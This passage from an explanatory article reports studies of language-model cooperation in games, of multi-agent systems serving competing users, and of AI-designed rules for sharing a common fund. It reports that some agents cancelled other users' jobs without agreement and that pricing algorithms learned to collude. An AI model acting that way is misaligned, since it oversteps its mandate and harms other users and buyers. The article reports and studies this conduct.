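A fairer test compares the same model with and without extended reasoning. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers, including two such pairs. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39 and 40 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 per cent with it. Extended reasoning therefore does not seem to make models selfish in general, though Qwen3-8B almost stopped cooperating when Bin Tareaf told it to reason step by step.

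Newer models behave differently from older ones, but not in a consistent direction. Across the three generations of OpenAI's small "Mini" models that Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50.3 to 38.5 and then 6.3 per cent. In Google's "Flash" models, it rose from 8.3 to 28.5 and then 56.8 per cent. Across all the models tested, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are only roughly comparable, because nine of the larger models played only against fixed programs, while the other 16 also played each other.

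Two models with fairly high cooperation rates can also play very differently. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten, as a selfish player protecting a reputation would. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. It cooperated 93 per cent of the time after a partner had cooperated but only 4.5 per cent after a defection, much like a human conditional cooperator.

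### Agents working for different users

A model in one of these games only has to choose a letter or a number. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five newer models on tasks closer to the work people use them for: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and terra, and Qwen3.8-max. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could act through software tools. In 77 scenarios, several users made requests that competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The study compared a team, in which each user had a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The table gives results for the two Claude models when the agents in a team could message each other.

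| Task and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (share of the best possible value) | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software changes before a deadline (share of the best possible value) | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Full clinic (urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked) | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

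People in common-pool games usually do badly because they take too much, but many of these agents did nothing. In the budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value, so leaving other users' jobs alone did not necessarily help the group.

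Talking also helped less reliably than it does among people. Messages raised the Opus 5 team's score in the budget task from 7 to 30 per cent. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

Much of the problem seems to have been that nobody set priorities. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value, Claude teams serving four or eight users outperformed the coordinator. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95 per cent. This shows that separate agents can do the task well, but not that teams are better, since the coordinator did not receive those instructions.

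### From a game to deployment

A model's cooperative choice is weak evidence of a lasting trait, since rewording the prompt or updating the model can change the choice. A selfish choice is also ambiguous, because a model told that it is playing a game with points may treat earning them as its task, and it might act differently when working for a customer.

Cooperation in a game also does not guarantee good results for a group. Claude models were the most cooperative in Affonso's games, but teams of their successors got less than a third of the possible value from the shared budget. An agent can be willing to help others and still not know whose job should go first.

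Cooperation between agents is not always desirable either. An agent that contributes generously to a common fund may be spending its user's money. Two sellers' agents that cooperate could keep prices high for buyers, and Affonso cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being told to. A company would learn more about how its agent will behave by testing the exact version it plans to use, with the same instructions and tools and with realistic partners.

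### AI systems that design the rules

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), people played the public goods game and an AI system decided how to share out the fund. One player in each group of four received 10 coins per round, and the other three received between 2 and 10 each, depending on the condition. The fund grew by 60 per cent before the system divided it.

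The researchers recorded how people played and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players. They tested the rule on new people, used the results to improve the simulation, and repeated the process.

New groups played under the AI's rule and one of three standard rules, then voted on which to use in a final, paid game. To see how the standard rules differ, suppose one player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three others have 2 coins each and contribute both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

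| Standard rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives | Vote for the AI's rule over this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule resembled the last of these but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. It penalised free riders without the waste of a fine, because the money went to other players. This is possible only when someone controls the fund and can exclude free riders from it, which nobody can do with street lighting. When inequality was greatest, the AI's rule won 47.4 per cent of votes against the last rule in the table, so neither was reliably more popular. But it won 63.3 per cent against human referees whom the researchers had trained and paid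 to attract votes.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, studied a repeated trust game with a common pool. In each round, a planner gave four players money from the pool. The players chose how much to return, and each unit returned added 1.4 units to the pool, which could hold at most 200. When the planner divided the money equally, only 5 per cent of games still had all four players active after 40 rounds. Sharing in proportion to past returns kept more games going, but it permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing, and no game finished with all four players active. An AI planner usually excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. About 36 per cent of its games finished with all four players active, and players kept about two and a half times as much money as under the proportional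 rule.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule based on what the AI did. The rule shared money in proportion to past returns until the pool was nearly full, then moved towards equal shares. It divided almost none of a 150-unit pool equally, about a third of a 190-unit pool, and all of a 200-unit pool. In a direct comparison, players kept about as much under this rule as under the AI planner, with less inequality. Players later earned more under a retrained planner, again with greater inequality.

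Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained how the rule worked but told players only the AI planner's goal, so the explanation may account for part of the preference. All the participants came from the United Kingdom and the United States.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the method to larger networks with many overlapping local pools. Its players are simulated, so it does not show whether people would accept its rules and respond well to them.
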